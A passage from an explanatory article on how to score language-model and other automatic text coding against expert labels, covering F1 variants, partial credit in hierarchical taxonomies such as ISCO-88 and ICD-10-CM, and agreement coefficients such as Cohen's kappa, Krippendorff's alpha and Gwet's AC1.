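At 1% prevalence in the table above, the model puts 2.78% of texts in the category, so its precision is 0.8 × 0.01 / 0.0278, or about 29%. The projection can't be used to calculate recall from precision. It also assumes that the texts within a category are about as hard to classify in the new corpus as in the old one, which is doubtful if the new texts come from another country or decade.

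The false-positive rate is also less stable than the table suggests. For 503 (equality), it is an average over all the other codes, and a model mistakes welfare sentences for equality far more often than sentences about the army. A corpus with more welfare sentences therefore has a higher false-positive rate for 503, even with the same model. This is why Opitz's method needs the whole confusion table rather than one rate per category.

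### Categories with one text, or none

Macro F1 gives a category with one text as much weight as a category with 900. If a taxonomy has 56 categories and the sample contains a single text from one of them, that text alone can change macro F1 by up to 1.8 points. In a sample of 1,000, the same text changes accuracy by 0.1 points. The human coder may also have mislabeled that text.

Some categories will have no reference texts. If the model never uses such a category either, the category's F1 is zero divided by zero, and researchers have to pick a convention. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) sets precision, recall and F1 to zero whenever the denominator is zero. Baygin and colleagues' software returns no value instead. Adding an unused category D to the table of 1,000 texts would lower macro F1 from 0.54 to 0.41 under the zero rule and leave it unchanged if the average skipped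 D. If the average skips only categories that appear in neither the reference labels nor the model's answers, a single answer of "D" brings the category back in with a score of zero. A macro F1 for a large taxonomy is hard to interpret unless the study lists which categories went into the average.

Researchers use the name "macro F1" for two formulas, which explains the odd title of Opitz and Burst's note. One formula averages the categories' F1 scores, as above. The other averages precision and recall separately over all categories, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. On the table of 1,000 texts, the results are close, 0.54 and 0.56 (counting C's undefined precision as zero). But Opitz and Burst prove that the second formula never gives the lower score and that the gap can approach 0.5.

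One of Opitz and Burst's examples has 100 texts in category *a* and 10,100 in category *b*. The model labels all the *a* texts correctly but also labels 10,000 of the *b* texts as *a*, so only about 2% of its labels are correct. Precision is 1% for *a* and 100% for *b*, while recall is 100% for *a* and 1% for *b*. Each category's F1 is about 0.02, so averaging the F1 scores gives 0.02. Average precision and average recall are both 0.505, so calculating F1 from those averages gives 0.505. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores, and ask researchers at least to name the formula they used.

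Five years later, the advice was still not widely followed. Opitz examined 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their measure. Nearly three quarters either gave no reason for choosing it or used a stock phrase such as "as is standard". One competing team reported that it had tuned its system without knowing that the organisers calculated macro F1 the other way.

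### What the formula leaves out

Some critics object to F1 itself, whichever average a study uses. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, gives the example of the word "water", which is a noun about 90% of the time and otherwise a verb. A program that always answers "noun" has a recall of 100%, a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.95 for nouns, without reading the sentence. According to Powers, developers of language software had raised their F1 scores by replacing statistical methods with this kind of guess.

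F1 doesn't reflect the program's failure on verbs because its formula omits true negatives, the texts that the model correctly left out of the category. Baygin and colleagues hold the other counts at 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives, and F1 stays at 0.90 as they raise true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 also depends on which category is treated as positive. In another of their examples, the same labels give an F1 of 0.73 for the rare category and 0.98 for the common one.

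Leaving out true negatives is defensible for a single code in a large taxonomy. Almost any model can tell that a sentence about pensions is not about the army, and a measure that counted thousands of such easy rejections would mostly reflect them. Christen and colleagues accept F1 where correct rejections are of no interest, as in a search, but consider it unsuitable elsewhere. In single-label coding, a correct rejection for one category is often a correct label for another, so macro F1 does reflect the missed verbs in Powers's example, where the average over nouns and verbs is 0.47.

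Models with the same F1 can differ widely in how often they assign a category, which is a problem for anyone measuring how common a topic is. Christen and colleagues give confusion tables for 1,000 objects, 300 of them in the category of interest, all with an F1 of 0.769. One table has 94% precision and 65% recall, and another has 65% precision and 93% recall. If these were codings of a party programme, the first would put the topic's share at 20.7% and the second at 42.8%, when the true figure is 30%. Christen and colleagues advise against ever reporting F1 without precision and recall.

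They also rewrite F1 as an ordinary weighted average, *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × precision, where

*p* = (TP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN)

The weight *p* depends on the model's own answers. For category B in the table of 1,000 texts it is 80/120, so recall counts twice as much as precision, while for A the two count almost equally. Christen and colleagues compare this to measuring with an elastic ruler. The objection has some force, but the changing weight is also what makes a harmonic mean useful. F1 always gives more weight to whichever of precision and recall is lower, so a model can't make up for missing half of a category by being precise about the other half. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether a project can say in advance how much each kind of error matters. If it can, Christen and colleagues suggest fixing the weights and using the ordinary average.

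### Choosing what to report

Accuracy, and so micro F1, estimates the chance that the model will label the next text from the same corpus correctly, which may be what someone coding a whole archive wants to know. Macro F1 suits a project in which rare categories matter as much as common ones. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), a test of language models on sorting software requirements, gives the usual argument for macro F1, that the largest category can dominate weighted F1 and that micro F1 weights each prediction equally instead of each class.

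Weighted F1 is the hardest to justify. It keeps single-text categories from dominating the average, but so does accuracy, and Opitz finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1. It can even go up when a model makes another mistake. For example, if a model labels 100 As and 100 Bs all as A, its weighted F1 is 0.3333. If one more A is added and the model wrongly labels it B, the score rises to 0.3339, because the extra text gives more weight to A, the category with the better score.

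Macro F1 doesn't treat categories quite equally either, because each category's precision depends on how common the other categories are. If A, B and C had 300 texts each and the model handled each category exactly as before, macro F1 would drop from 0.54 to 0.41. Balanced accuracy, the average of the categories' recalls (also called macro recall), would stay at 0.50. It equals the accuracy the model would have if all categories were the same size.

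Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for it in a setting close to political coding. They want to choose an automatic judge that labels the outputs of several AI models, so that they can compare how often each model breaks a rule. If a model's true rate is *x*, the judge reports

*y* = recall × *x* + false-positive rate × (1 − *x*)

If the true share of outputs in a category differs by Δ*x* between two models, a judge will report a difference of (recall − false-positive rate) × Δ*x*. The factor in brackets is Youden's J, and with two categories balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so a judge with higher balanced accuracy shrinks real differences less. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing the judge by balanced accuracy found the one that ranked the models best 75% of the time, against 71% for macro F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation assumes that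 a judge makes errors at the same rate whichever model it is judging. A researcher comparing party programmes would have to assume that the coder makes errors at the same rate for every party.

In one of Collot and colleagues' worked examples, 83 of 1,000 texts break a rule. Judge A flags 196 texts and is right about 63 of them, while judge B flags 116 and is right about 47. A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75), but B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro F1. Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice, which is true for comparing models. But A's labels give a rule-breaking rate of 19.6% and B's give 11.6%, when the true rate is 8.3%, so a researcher who wanted to estimate the rate from uncorrected labels would do better with B. They also concede that in a long-tailed scheme, a few rare categories with sparse or noisy labels can make balanced accuracy volatile, a problem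 it shares with macro F1.

Powers prefers Youden's J, under the name informedness, when there is a trustworthy reference, and the Matthews correlation coefficient when neither set of labels has priority. The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between the two sets of labels, 1 for a perfect match and 0 for what chance would produce. With two categories it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TN + FN)(TP + FN)(TN + FP))

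where TN is the number of true negatives. In Baygin and colleagues' example with the constant F1 of 0.90, it climbs from −0.10 to 0.90 as the true negatives accumulate. Its version for several categories gives 0.61 for the table of 1,000 texts. However, it is as sensitive to prevalence as F1. For their model with the 10% false-positive rate it falls from 0.70 to 0.07 between a prevalence of 50% and one of 0.1%. For C alone it has no value, because the model never used that label. Opitz adds that it can rise after an error, as weighted F1 can.

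Many measures are defensible, and the choice among them can determine which system wins a competition. Opitz recalculated the results of a 2017 competition on the sentiment of tweets, in which the organisers had ranked 37 teams by macro recall. The team with the highest accuracy had come fifth. Opitz recommends reporting both accuracy and macro recall, plus each category's recall if there are few categories.

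A table with the precision, recall and number of texts for every category hides the least, but it is long for a scheme like ISCO-88, and its rows for rare categories are rough estimates. Baygin and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion. For category B, where the model found 40 of 80 texts, the 95% interval for recall is 39% to 61%. For C, where it found none of 20, the interval is 0% to 16%. A model that finds 10% of C texts on average would still miss all 20 about 12% of the time.

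## How should a near miss be scored?

Suppose a job's reference label is 3433, bookkeepers. One model answers 3439, a leftover category for administrative associate professionals, and another answers 5122, cooks. The first answer is wrong only in its last digit, but exact accuracy gives both models zero for this job, and F1 calculated on the unit groups also treats them alike. Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025), in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, call this pass/fail scoring. The alternatives give partial credit, and most use the taxonomy to decide how much.

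### Credit for shared ancestors

Researchers can report accuracy separately for each level, as Yoshimura and Kashima did with the Amazon reviews. The answer 3439 is then right at three of the four levels, and 5122 at none. This loses little information, but the best method may differ by level. In the Amazon experiment, full-path prompting was more accurate than top-down prompting at the leaf level but less accurate at the top level.

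Hierarchical precision, recall and F1 combine the levels into one score. Plaud and colleagues credit the measure to a 2006 paper by Svetlana Kiritchenko and co-workers. It compares sets of ancestors, where *A*(*y*) is again a category together with everything above it. If *y* is the reference label and *ŷ* is the model's answer, then

hP = |*A*(*ŷ*) ∩ *A*(*y*)| / |*A*(*ŷ*)|

hR = |*A*(*ŷ*) ∩ *A*(*y*)| / |*A*(*y*)|

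hF1 = 2 × hP × hR / (hP + hR)

The vertical bars denote the number of categories in a set. For 3433 and 3439, the sets are {3, 34, 343, 3433} and {3, 34, 343, 3439}. They share three of their four categories, so all three measures equal 0.75. The cook's code shares no categories with the bookkeeper's, so it scores 0.

When every label is a complete code, a text's score is the number of correct levels divided by the number of levels. The average score over many texts is therefore the average of the accuracies at each level. For top-down prompting without examples on the Amazon reviews, this average is (0.847 + 0.576 + 0.436) / 3 = 0.62, although the model found the right leaf for only 44% of reviews.

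The same kind of miss scores lower in a shallower scheme. On manifestos, a model that answers 503 (equality) when the reference is 504 (welfare expansion) gets one of two levels right and scores 0.5. A model that always chose a sibling of the right code would never be exactly right in either scheme, but its hierarchical F1 would be 0.5 on manifestos and 0.75 on occupations. Hierarchical F1 is therefore not comparable across taxonomies of different depth.

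Scores aren't always comparable within one taxonomy either, because researchers disagree about whether to count the root, the single point above the top-level categories. Plaud and colleagues leave it out. Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification*, count it, which raises the sibling scores to 0.80 and 0.67 and gives the cook 0.20 for sharing only the root. Counting any level that is the same for every item raises scores in this way. *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (2026), which applies the measure to biological classification, drops kingdom and phylum because they are the same for all its samples.

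Ancestor sets also work for codes that stop before the most detailed level. In the earlier crop growers example, where the reference is 6110 and the model answers 6111, precision is 3/4, recall is 1 and hierarchical F1 is 0.86.

### When hierarchical F1 is ordinary F1

Plaud and colleagues prove that hierarchical F1 equals ordinary F1 over the categories at all levels if every prediction is coherent, with no ancestors missing. Hierarchical F1 differs only in adding the ancestors that a prediction left out. If none are missing, the shared categories are the true positives, the predicted set has TP + FP members and the reference set has TP + FN, so hP and hR are ordinary precision and recall. The result holds for micro F1 and for F1 calculated per text and then averaged, but it doesn't cover macro F1.

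This is why a micro F1 pooled over all levels, such as Chen and colleagues' 68.9 for retrieved examples, already gives partial credit.

Ordinary F1 and hierarchical F1 differ when a model names a category without its parent. If it answers only "504", ordinary F1 over both levels is 0.67 because the domain is missing, while hierarchical F1 adds the domain and gives 1. A stricter variant, path-constrained F1, counts a category only if the prediction also includes all its ancestors, so "504" alone scores 0. In Plaud and colleagues' tests of trained classifiers, using this variant barely changed the ranking.

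The rule for turning probabilities into labels had more influence. Many classifiers assign a probability to each category, and researchers usually keep every category above 0.5. Plaud and colleagues give a counterexample in which a text belongs to category 1 with probability 0.75, and the children of category 1 have probabilities of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.20. Only category 1 passes the threshold, and predicting it alone gives an expected hierarchical F1 of 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.50. Adding the most likely child scores 1 if that child is correct and 0.5 if one of its siblings is correct, which gives an expected 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.55. The best threshold here is therefore below 0.35.

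In their second example, the children have probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0. Answering with the first child alone scores 0.725, and adding the second lowers this to 0.72, so the threshold should be above 0.35. No fixed threshold suits both texts, so Plaud and colleagues score classifiers over all possible thresholds. On a collection of news stories, a classifier that uses the label hierarchy had the best micro F1 at the 0.5 threshold, 87.1 against 86.7 for a simple classifier that ignores the hierarchy. Over all thresholds, the simple classifier was narrowly ahead on hierarchical F1, 93.7 to 93.4.

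Suppose a language model may stop early, and its minor group is certain to be right but its unit group is not. Stopping at the minor group scores 0.86, while guessing the unit group scores 1 if the guess is right and 0.75 if it is a sibling of the right answer. Guessing has the higher expected score once the chance of being right exceeds 43%, or 33% in a two-level scheme. Hierarchical F1 therefore rewards some specific answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

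### Counting steps through the tree

Another way to grade a miss is to count the steps from the model's answer to the reference label, going up to their lowest common ancestor and down again. Siblings are two steps apart. In ISCO-88, two unit groups in different major groups are eight steps apart, the longest possible path. Lanus and colleagues turn the distance into a score:

path score = (longest path − distance) / longest path

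Sibling labels get a path score of (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. When all the labels are leaves at the same depth, the path score equals hierarchical F1 without the root, so reporting both adds nothing. The two scores differ slightly when a label stops above the leaf level.

Kosmopoulos and colleagues propose a version of hierarchical F1 that ignores everything above the lowest common ancestor. For 3433 and 3439 that ancestor is 343, so the sets shrink to {343, 3433} and {343, 3439}, and the score is 1/2. The table compares the measures for five wrong answers when the reference is 3433.

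| Model's answer | Levels right | hF1 | hF1 with root | Lowest-common-ancestor F1 | Steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3439, other administrative associate professionals | 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3415, technical and commercial sales representatives | 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 3221, medical assistants | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 4121, accounting and bookkeeping clerks | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 8 |
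| 5122, cooks | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 8 |

The lowest-common-ancestor version gives a sibling miss a score of 0.5 at any depth, which removes part of the comparability problem. But a miss between top-level categories still scores 0.20 in a four-level scheme and 0.33 in a two-level one.

Kosmopoulos and colleagues object that using all the ancestors over-penalises errors at categories with many ancestors. Their examples suggest that this happens mainly in hierarchies where a category can have several parents. If a wrongly chosen category has two parents and only one is correct, the other counts as an extra mistake. In their example, this lowers hierarchical F1 from 0.67 to 0.57, while the lowest-common-ancestor version stays at 0.5. By contrast, in a strict tree like ISCO-88, with one label per text, each ancestor shared by the chosen and correct labels raises hierarchical F1, so a sibling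 miss deep in the tree is penalised less than one near the top.

Their comparison of fifteen systems from a 2011 competition shows that systems with the same hierarchical F1 can differ widely in accuracy. The systems sorted web pages into 27,875 categories arranged in up to five levels. Two of them tied at 0.497, although one had an accuracy of 28.4% and the other 15.3%. The second evidently made up the difference with near misses. The lowest-common-ancestor version of F1 separated them, at 0.440 and 0.374.

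A further weakness of ancestor sets is that they treat every level as equally informative. Plaud and colleagues describe a variant, proposed by Jack Valmadre in 2022, that weighs a category by how many leaves it rules out:

*I*(*y*) = log₂(leaves in the taxonomy / leaves under *y*)

In the manifesto scheme, a full code carries log₂ 56 = 5.81 bits. The economic domain has 16 codes, so identifying it correctly provides log₂(56/16) = 1.81 bits, and a sibling miss inside it scores 1.81 / 5.81 = 0.31. The freedom and democracy domain has only four codes, so a sibling miss there scores 0.66. Plain hierarchical F1 gives 0.5 in both cases. The information-weighted variant makes more sense in theory, but it hardly changed the ranking of the systems that Plaud and colleagues tested.

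### Prefixes of diagnosis codes

ICD-10-CM, the American edition of the international diagnosis codes, has about 72,000 codes that are valid for billing, all of them leaves of its hierarchy. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025) asked models to code notes from outpatient visits, each of which can need up to 12 codes. They calculated F1 for exact matches, for answers that match the reference down to one level above the leaf (prefix-1), and for answers that match it down to two levels above (prefix-2).

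Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had an exact score of 43.0 and prefix scores of 49.6 and 53.8. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, had a lower exact score of 41.6 but higher prefix scores of 51.3 and 54.6. The differences are small for a test of 120 notes, but a reader who saw only the prefix scores would choose Claude 3 Haiku.

Prefix matching is easy to explain, and for ISCO-88 prefix-1 is accuracy at the third level. In ICD-10-CM, however, the difference in meaning between codes one step apart varies. Codes I11.0 and I11.9 stand for hypertensive heart disease with and without heart failure, while M25.561 and M25.562 stand for pain in the right and left knee. Prefix-1 accepts either code of a pair for the other, although the first confusion is about whether the patient has heart failure and the second is about which knee hurts.

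### Bookkeepers, clerks and the shape of the tree

All these measures assume that labels close together in the tree are close in meaning, or at least that confusing them does less harm. The bookkeeper's row in the table is a counterexample. Langezaal and colleagues' model gave code 4121 to more than half of AsiaLymph's bookkeepers. That code covers much the same work as the correct one, but the first digits differ, so every measure gives this answer the same score as "cook". Coding the bookkeeper as a sales representative earns half credit because the first two digits match.

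Classifications differ on how closely they group bookkeepers and bookkeeping clerks. ISCO-08 puts them in different major groups, with bookkeepers at 3313 and bookkeeping clerks at 4311, according to World Of Taxonomy, a website that reproduces such schemes. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *551 Accounting Clerks and Bookkeepers* (2021) puts both in one minor group in the scheme for Australia and New Zealand, so confusing them there is a near miss. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* treats them as a single occupation, so the answer would be correct. The same mistake could therefore earn no credit, most of it or all of it, depending on the scheme.

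The manifesto codes have the opposite problem. Code 505, Welfare State Limitation, is a sibling of 504, Welfare State Expansion, so confusing the two gets half credit. On the project's left–right scale, however, 504 counts as left and 505 as right, so the error moves the party in the wrong direction. Confusing 504 with 701, Labour Groups, gets no credit but doesn't change the party's position, because both count as left.

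Lanus and colleagues argue that how serious an error is depends on the use. Mistaking a house cat for a dog is worse than mistaking it for a jaguar in a DNA study, but probably less serious for an animal-control camera. They suggest giving each link in the tree an adjustable weight, with the weights from the root to any leaf adding up to 1. In tests on invented models, the choice of weights could change which model scored higher. A cautious model that tended to answer with a parent category had the same ordinary F1 as an aggressive one that tended to answer with a child or sibling. On one of the weighted scores, the cautious model scored higher, 0.89 to 0.74, when most of the weight was near the leaves, and the aggressive one scored higher, 0.98 to 0.96, when most of it was near the root. With the weight near the leaves, another version of the score ranked a model that always chose the most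 distant category above the cautious one. No set of weights helps in the bookkeeper example, because the path from the root to 3433 shares no link with the path to 4121.

A team can also write its own scoring rules. *SLA-LENS* (2026), a system for labelling transcripts of language lessons, gives partial credit when two labels belong to the same family and suit the speaker's role, and reports this "Soft Score" next to exact accuracy. Such rules can reflect what matters in a project, but the scores aren't comparable across projects.

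### When partial credit is legitimate

Partial credit is easiest to defend when the later analysis ignores the distinction that the model missed. If a researcher wants only the share of a party's programme devoted to each policy domain, confusing 503 with 504 does not affect the result, because both codes belong to the same domain. Domain accuracy is then the right measure, and a blended score would obscure it.

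Langezaal and colleagues measured how wrong occupation codes affect estimates of workers' exposure to hazards. Health researchers look up each code in a job-exposure matrix, a table that estimates each occupation's likely exposure to dust, fumes or solvents. The model matched the experts' full code for 42.6% of jobs, but its codes led to the same result as the experts' codes on whether a worker was exposed in 89.9% to 98.6% of cases, depending on which of 12 exposures was examined. Scored this way, a wrong code loses no credit if it leads to the same exposure result, so coding a bookkeeper as a clerk would presumably not be penalized.

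The high figures are partly due to prevalence, however. For aromatic solvents, agreement was 89.9%, but calling every worker unexposed would have reached 76%. Among the 8,635 jobs that the experts' codes classed as exposed, the model's codes agreed on only 72.7%, so a study of solvents and lymphoma using the model's codes would wrongly count more than a quarter of the exposed jobs as unexposed.

Only the exact code counts when someone acts on the code itself or when a study is about the distinction at the lowest level of the hierarchy. An insurance claim coded for the wrong knee is wrong, no matter how many characters match. Researchers studying skill levels can't give partial credit for confusing bookkeepers with clerks. A project that counts how often parties promise to expand welfare (504) or cut it (505) has to distinguish the two codes, and half credit for confusing them would hide the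 most important error.

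## How is agreement with experts measured, and what counts as good?

Accuracy, F1 and the partial-credit scores treat one set of labels as correct. Agreement coefficients treat both sets alike, which suits comparing a model with an expert who may also be wrong. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of texts that get the same label from both. With one label per text, it equals accuracy, so it too can be high by chance when one label is common. Two coders who never read the texts but each answer "A" nine times out of ten will agree on more than 80% of them.

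Most other coefficients subtract this luck. If *P*ₒ is raw agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

coefficient = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate chance agreement, *P*ₑ.

### Several ideas of chance

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two coders. By chance he meant that each coder assigns labels at random but keeps their own overall shares. If one coder puts a share *p*ₖ of the texts in category *k* and the other a share *q*ₖ, then

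*P*ₑ = Σ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ

In the earlier table of 1,000 texts, the reference has 900 As, 80 Bs and 20 Cs, and the model's labels are 960 As, 40 Bs and no Cs. Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.867. The raw agreement of 0.94 gives a kappa of (0.94 − 0.867) / (1 − 0.867), or about 0.55.

Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters, as long as every text has the same number. Raw agreement is the share of rater pairs who agree on a text, averaged over the texts. If *n* raters label a text and *n*ₖ of them choose category *k*, the share for that text is Σ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)). Chance agreement is calculated as if all raters drew labels at random from one common pool, so *P*ₑ = Σ *π*ₖ², where *π*ₖ is category *k*'s share of all the labels.

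Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two labels on the same text, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn from the whole pool. If the pool has *m* labels, *m*ₖ of them in category *k*, and any two different labels count as a full disagreement, then *D*ₑ = 1 − Σ *m*ₖ(*m*ₖ − 1) / (*m*(*m* − 1)). As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out, alpha works with several annotators and with missing labels, so it suits projects in which each expert labels only part of the material.

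PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, is 2*P*ₒ − 1. It sets chance agreement at one half, as if both coders chose between two categories by tossing a fair coin. With *q* categories, the same assumption gives a chance agreement of 1/*q*.

Kilem Gwet's AC1 rests on a different picture, in which coders know the answer for most texts and guess, evenly across the categories, on the rest. It estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the coders use the categories:

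*P*ₑ = Σ *π*ₖ(1 − *π*ₖ) / (*q* − 1)

AC2 adds partial credit. Every pair of categories gets a weight between 0 and 1, raw agreement becomes the average weight across the rated items, and the chance term is *T* × Σ *π*ₖ(1 − *π*ₖ) / (*q*(*q* − 1)), where *T* is the sum of all the weights in the *q* × *q* table.

The next table applies the coefficients to the model's 1,000 labels and to those of a program that answers "A" every time.

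| Coefficient | Chance agreement for the model | Model | Always "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | none | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.867 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.869 | 0.54 | −0.04 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.869 | 0.54 | −0.04 |
| PABAK, two-category formula | 0.500 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| PABAK, three categories | 0.333 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.066 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

With 1,000 texts, the choice among Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and alpha makes little difference, but using PABAK or AC1 instead makes a large one.

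### The prevalence paradox

If the three categories were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 94% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.91. With 900 texts in one category, it gives 0.55. Statisticians call this combination of near-perfect raw agreement and mediocre kappa the prevalence paradox. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 political science studies. In one of them, raw agreement was 98.7% but alpha was 0.87. These figures are consistent if roughly one text in twenty belongs to the rarer category.

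One response is that kappa is unfair to skewed data. The model in the earlier environmental protection example has the same error rates on relevant and irrelevant texts at every prevalence. Its kappa is 0.78 when half the texts are relevant and 0.79 when a tenth are, but 0.41 at a prevalence of 1% and 0.07 at 0.1%. Raw agreement rises from 89% to 98% as relevant texts become rarer. A researcher who sees only the kappa of 0.07 might blame the prompt, though the low value is largely due to how few texts in the corpus are relevant.

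The opposite response is that kappa is right to give no credit for easy cases, such as the 900 As that a program can match without reading. Kappa gives that program 0, while PABAK gives it 0.80 or 0.85 and AC1 gives it 0.89. PABAK is raw agreement rescaled on the assumption that chance picks every category equally often, so a match on a common category counts as much as a match on a rare one. The more skewed the data, the higher PABAK scores a coder who always chooses the common category. AC1 gives a similar result because its formula assumes that coders rarely guess when the data are skewed.

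For taxonomies, the second response seems stronger. Most projects build a detailed scheme because they want the detail, so a coefficient that is high when the model never finds a rare code is of little use to them. But a low kappa can result from either poor coding or a rare category, so it needs to be reported with the confusion table. Rare codes can also push the coefficient below zero. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) notes this for alpha in its own data on how research papers report human annotation.

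### Agreement on nested labels

Plain kappa, like exact accuracy, gives no credit for near misses. The easiest remedy is to calculate a separate coefficient for each level. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) sorts web pages with a three-level subject scheme modelled on library classification. On 2,017 random pages, DeepSeek-V3, an open model from late 2024, had an average kappa with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 0.92 at the top level, 0.86 at the second and 0.71 at the third. Because all the raters were language models, these figures show how consistently models apply the scheme, not how well they match experts. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, also used panels of models and found that alpha tended to fall at deeper layers. They also report how many of the labels the raters used, because raters who use only a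 few labels can agree well while leaving most of the scheme unused.

Kappa can rise or fall at deeper levels of a hierarchy. Raw agreement falls or stays the same, because two coders who choose the same leaf also agree on every category above it. Chance agreement also tends to fall, because coders are less likely to match by luck when there are more categories. The change in kappa depends on how much each one changes.

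A stable kappa down the levels of a hierarchy doesn't mean that the lower levels are as easy to code, because chance agreement falls when categories are divided. Suppose two coders both put 90% of texts in domain X and 10% in domain Y, and agree on the domain for 94% of texts. Chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.67. If X divides into nine codes that each coder uses equally often, while Y has a single code, chance agreement at the lower level is only 0.10. If the coders agree on the exact code for 90% of texts, kappa rises to 0.89. If they agree on 70%, kappa stays at 0.67, even though they disagree on five times as many texts as at the domain level.

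To get one number for the whole tree, a researcher can use a weighted kappa, which has the same form as alpha:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average distance between the coders' labels) / (average distance expected by chance)

The distance can be one minus the path score, so sibling categories in ISCO-88 are 0.25 apart, and a bookkeeper and a cook are 1 apart. Alpha can use the same distances. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) define alpha for any measure of disagreement that is symmetric, bounded and zero for identical labels, and tree distances meet these conditions.

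When all labels are leaves at the same depth, this distance is the share of levels on which two labels differ. Weighted kappa is then the average of the kappas at each level, weighted by chance disagreement, 1 − *P*ₑ. In the example with 90% agreement on codes, the weights are 0.18 for the domain and 0.90 for the code, so the code counts five times as much, and the weighted kappa is (0.18 × 0.67 + 0.90 × 0.89) / 1.08 = 0.85. Tree-weighted coefficients often give broad categories less weight than readers might expect, so it is safer to report kappa for each level as well.

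For texts with several labels, researchers can measure agreement with Jaccard overlap, which is the number of labels both raters chose divided by the number either chose. If one coder records heart disease and knee pain and another records only heart disease, the overlap is 1/2. Researchers can use one minus the overlap as the distance in alpha. *Essential-Web* has a more generous rule, by which two raters agree if their sets of one or two labels share any member, so these two coders would agree fully. Because this rule also makes chance matches more common, Essential AI calculates chance agreement from how often each rater gives one or two labels and which ones. Jaccard overlap can also compare two codes in a hierarchy if each code is grouped with its ancestors. Codes 3433 and 3439 share three of the five categories in either path (3, 34 and 343), an overlap of 0.6.

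### "Substantial" and "almost perfect"

Many papers describe their coefficients in words, usually with the bands that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. A kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 counts as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect. Landis and Koch admitted that these divisions were arbitrary.

Researchers don't apply these labels consistently either. Fereidouni, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews*, call kappas of 0.87 and 0.78 both "substantial". *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, calls an alpha of 0.19 "poor", though 0.19 is "slight" on Landis and Koch's kappa scale. *Who Annotates in NLP?* calls an alpha of 0.585 "decent". Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha, recommended at least 0.80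 for firm conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones, so by his rule 0.585 is too low for either.

A bigger problem is that the verbal band depends on the coefficient, the prevalence of the categories and the level of the taxonomy. Agreement on the 1,000 labels above is "moderate" by Cohen's kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. The coders in the nested example move from "substantial" to "almost perfect" even though they agree less often. Verbal bands therefore mean little without the raw agreement, the category sizes and the name of the coefficient.

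### Experts as the yardstick

A more useful standard is the agreement among trained people on the same task. An alpha of 0.55 would be disappointing where experts reach 0.90, but about the best one could hope for where they reach 0.57. Nakamura and colleagues built their study around this comparison. They drew 100 random texts from each of the 14 studies, and the three of them, all doctoral students in political science or public policy, coded the texts with the same written codebooks they gave to 13 language models. They did not discuss hard cases, because the models could not have used the results. Alpha among the three people was 0.61, and all but one of the models, an older and weaker one, scored between 0.47 and 0.64. On the harder tasks, the people reached only 0.28 and the models 0.29 to 0.44. The tasks had two categories and no hierarchy. The codebooks came from descriptions in the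 published articles, so the human figures could be lower than the original teams would have reached.

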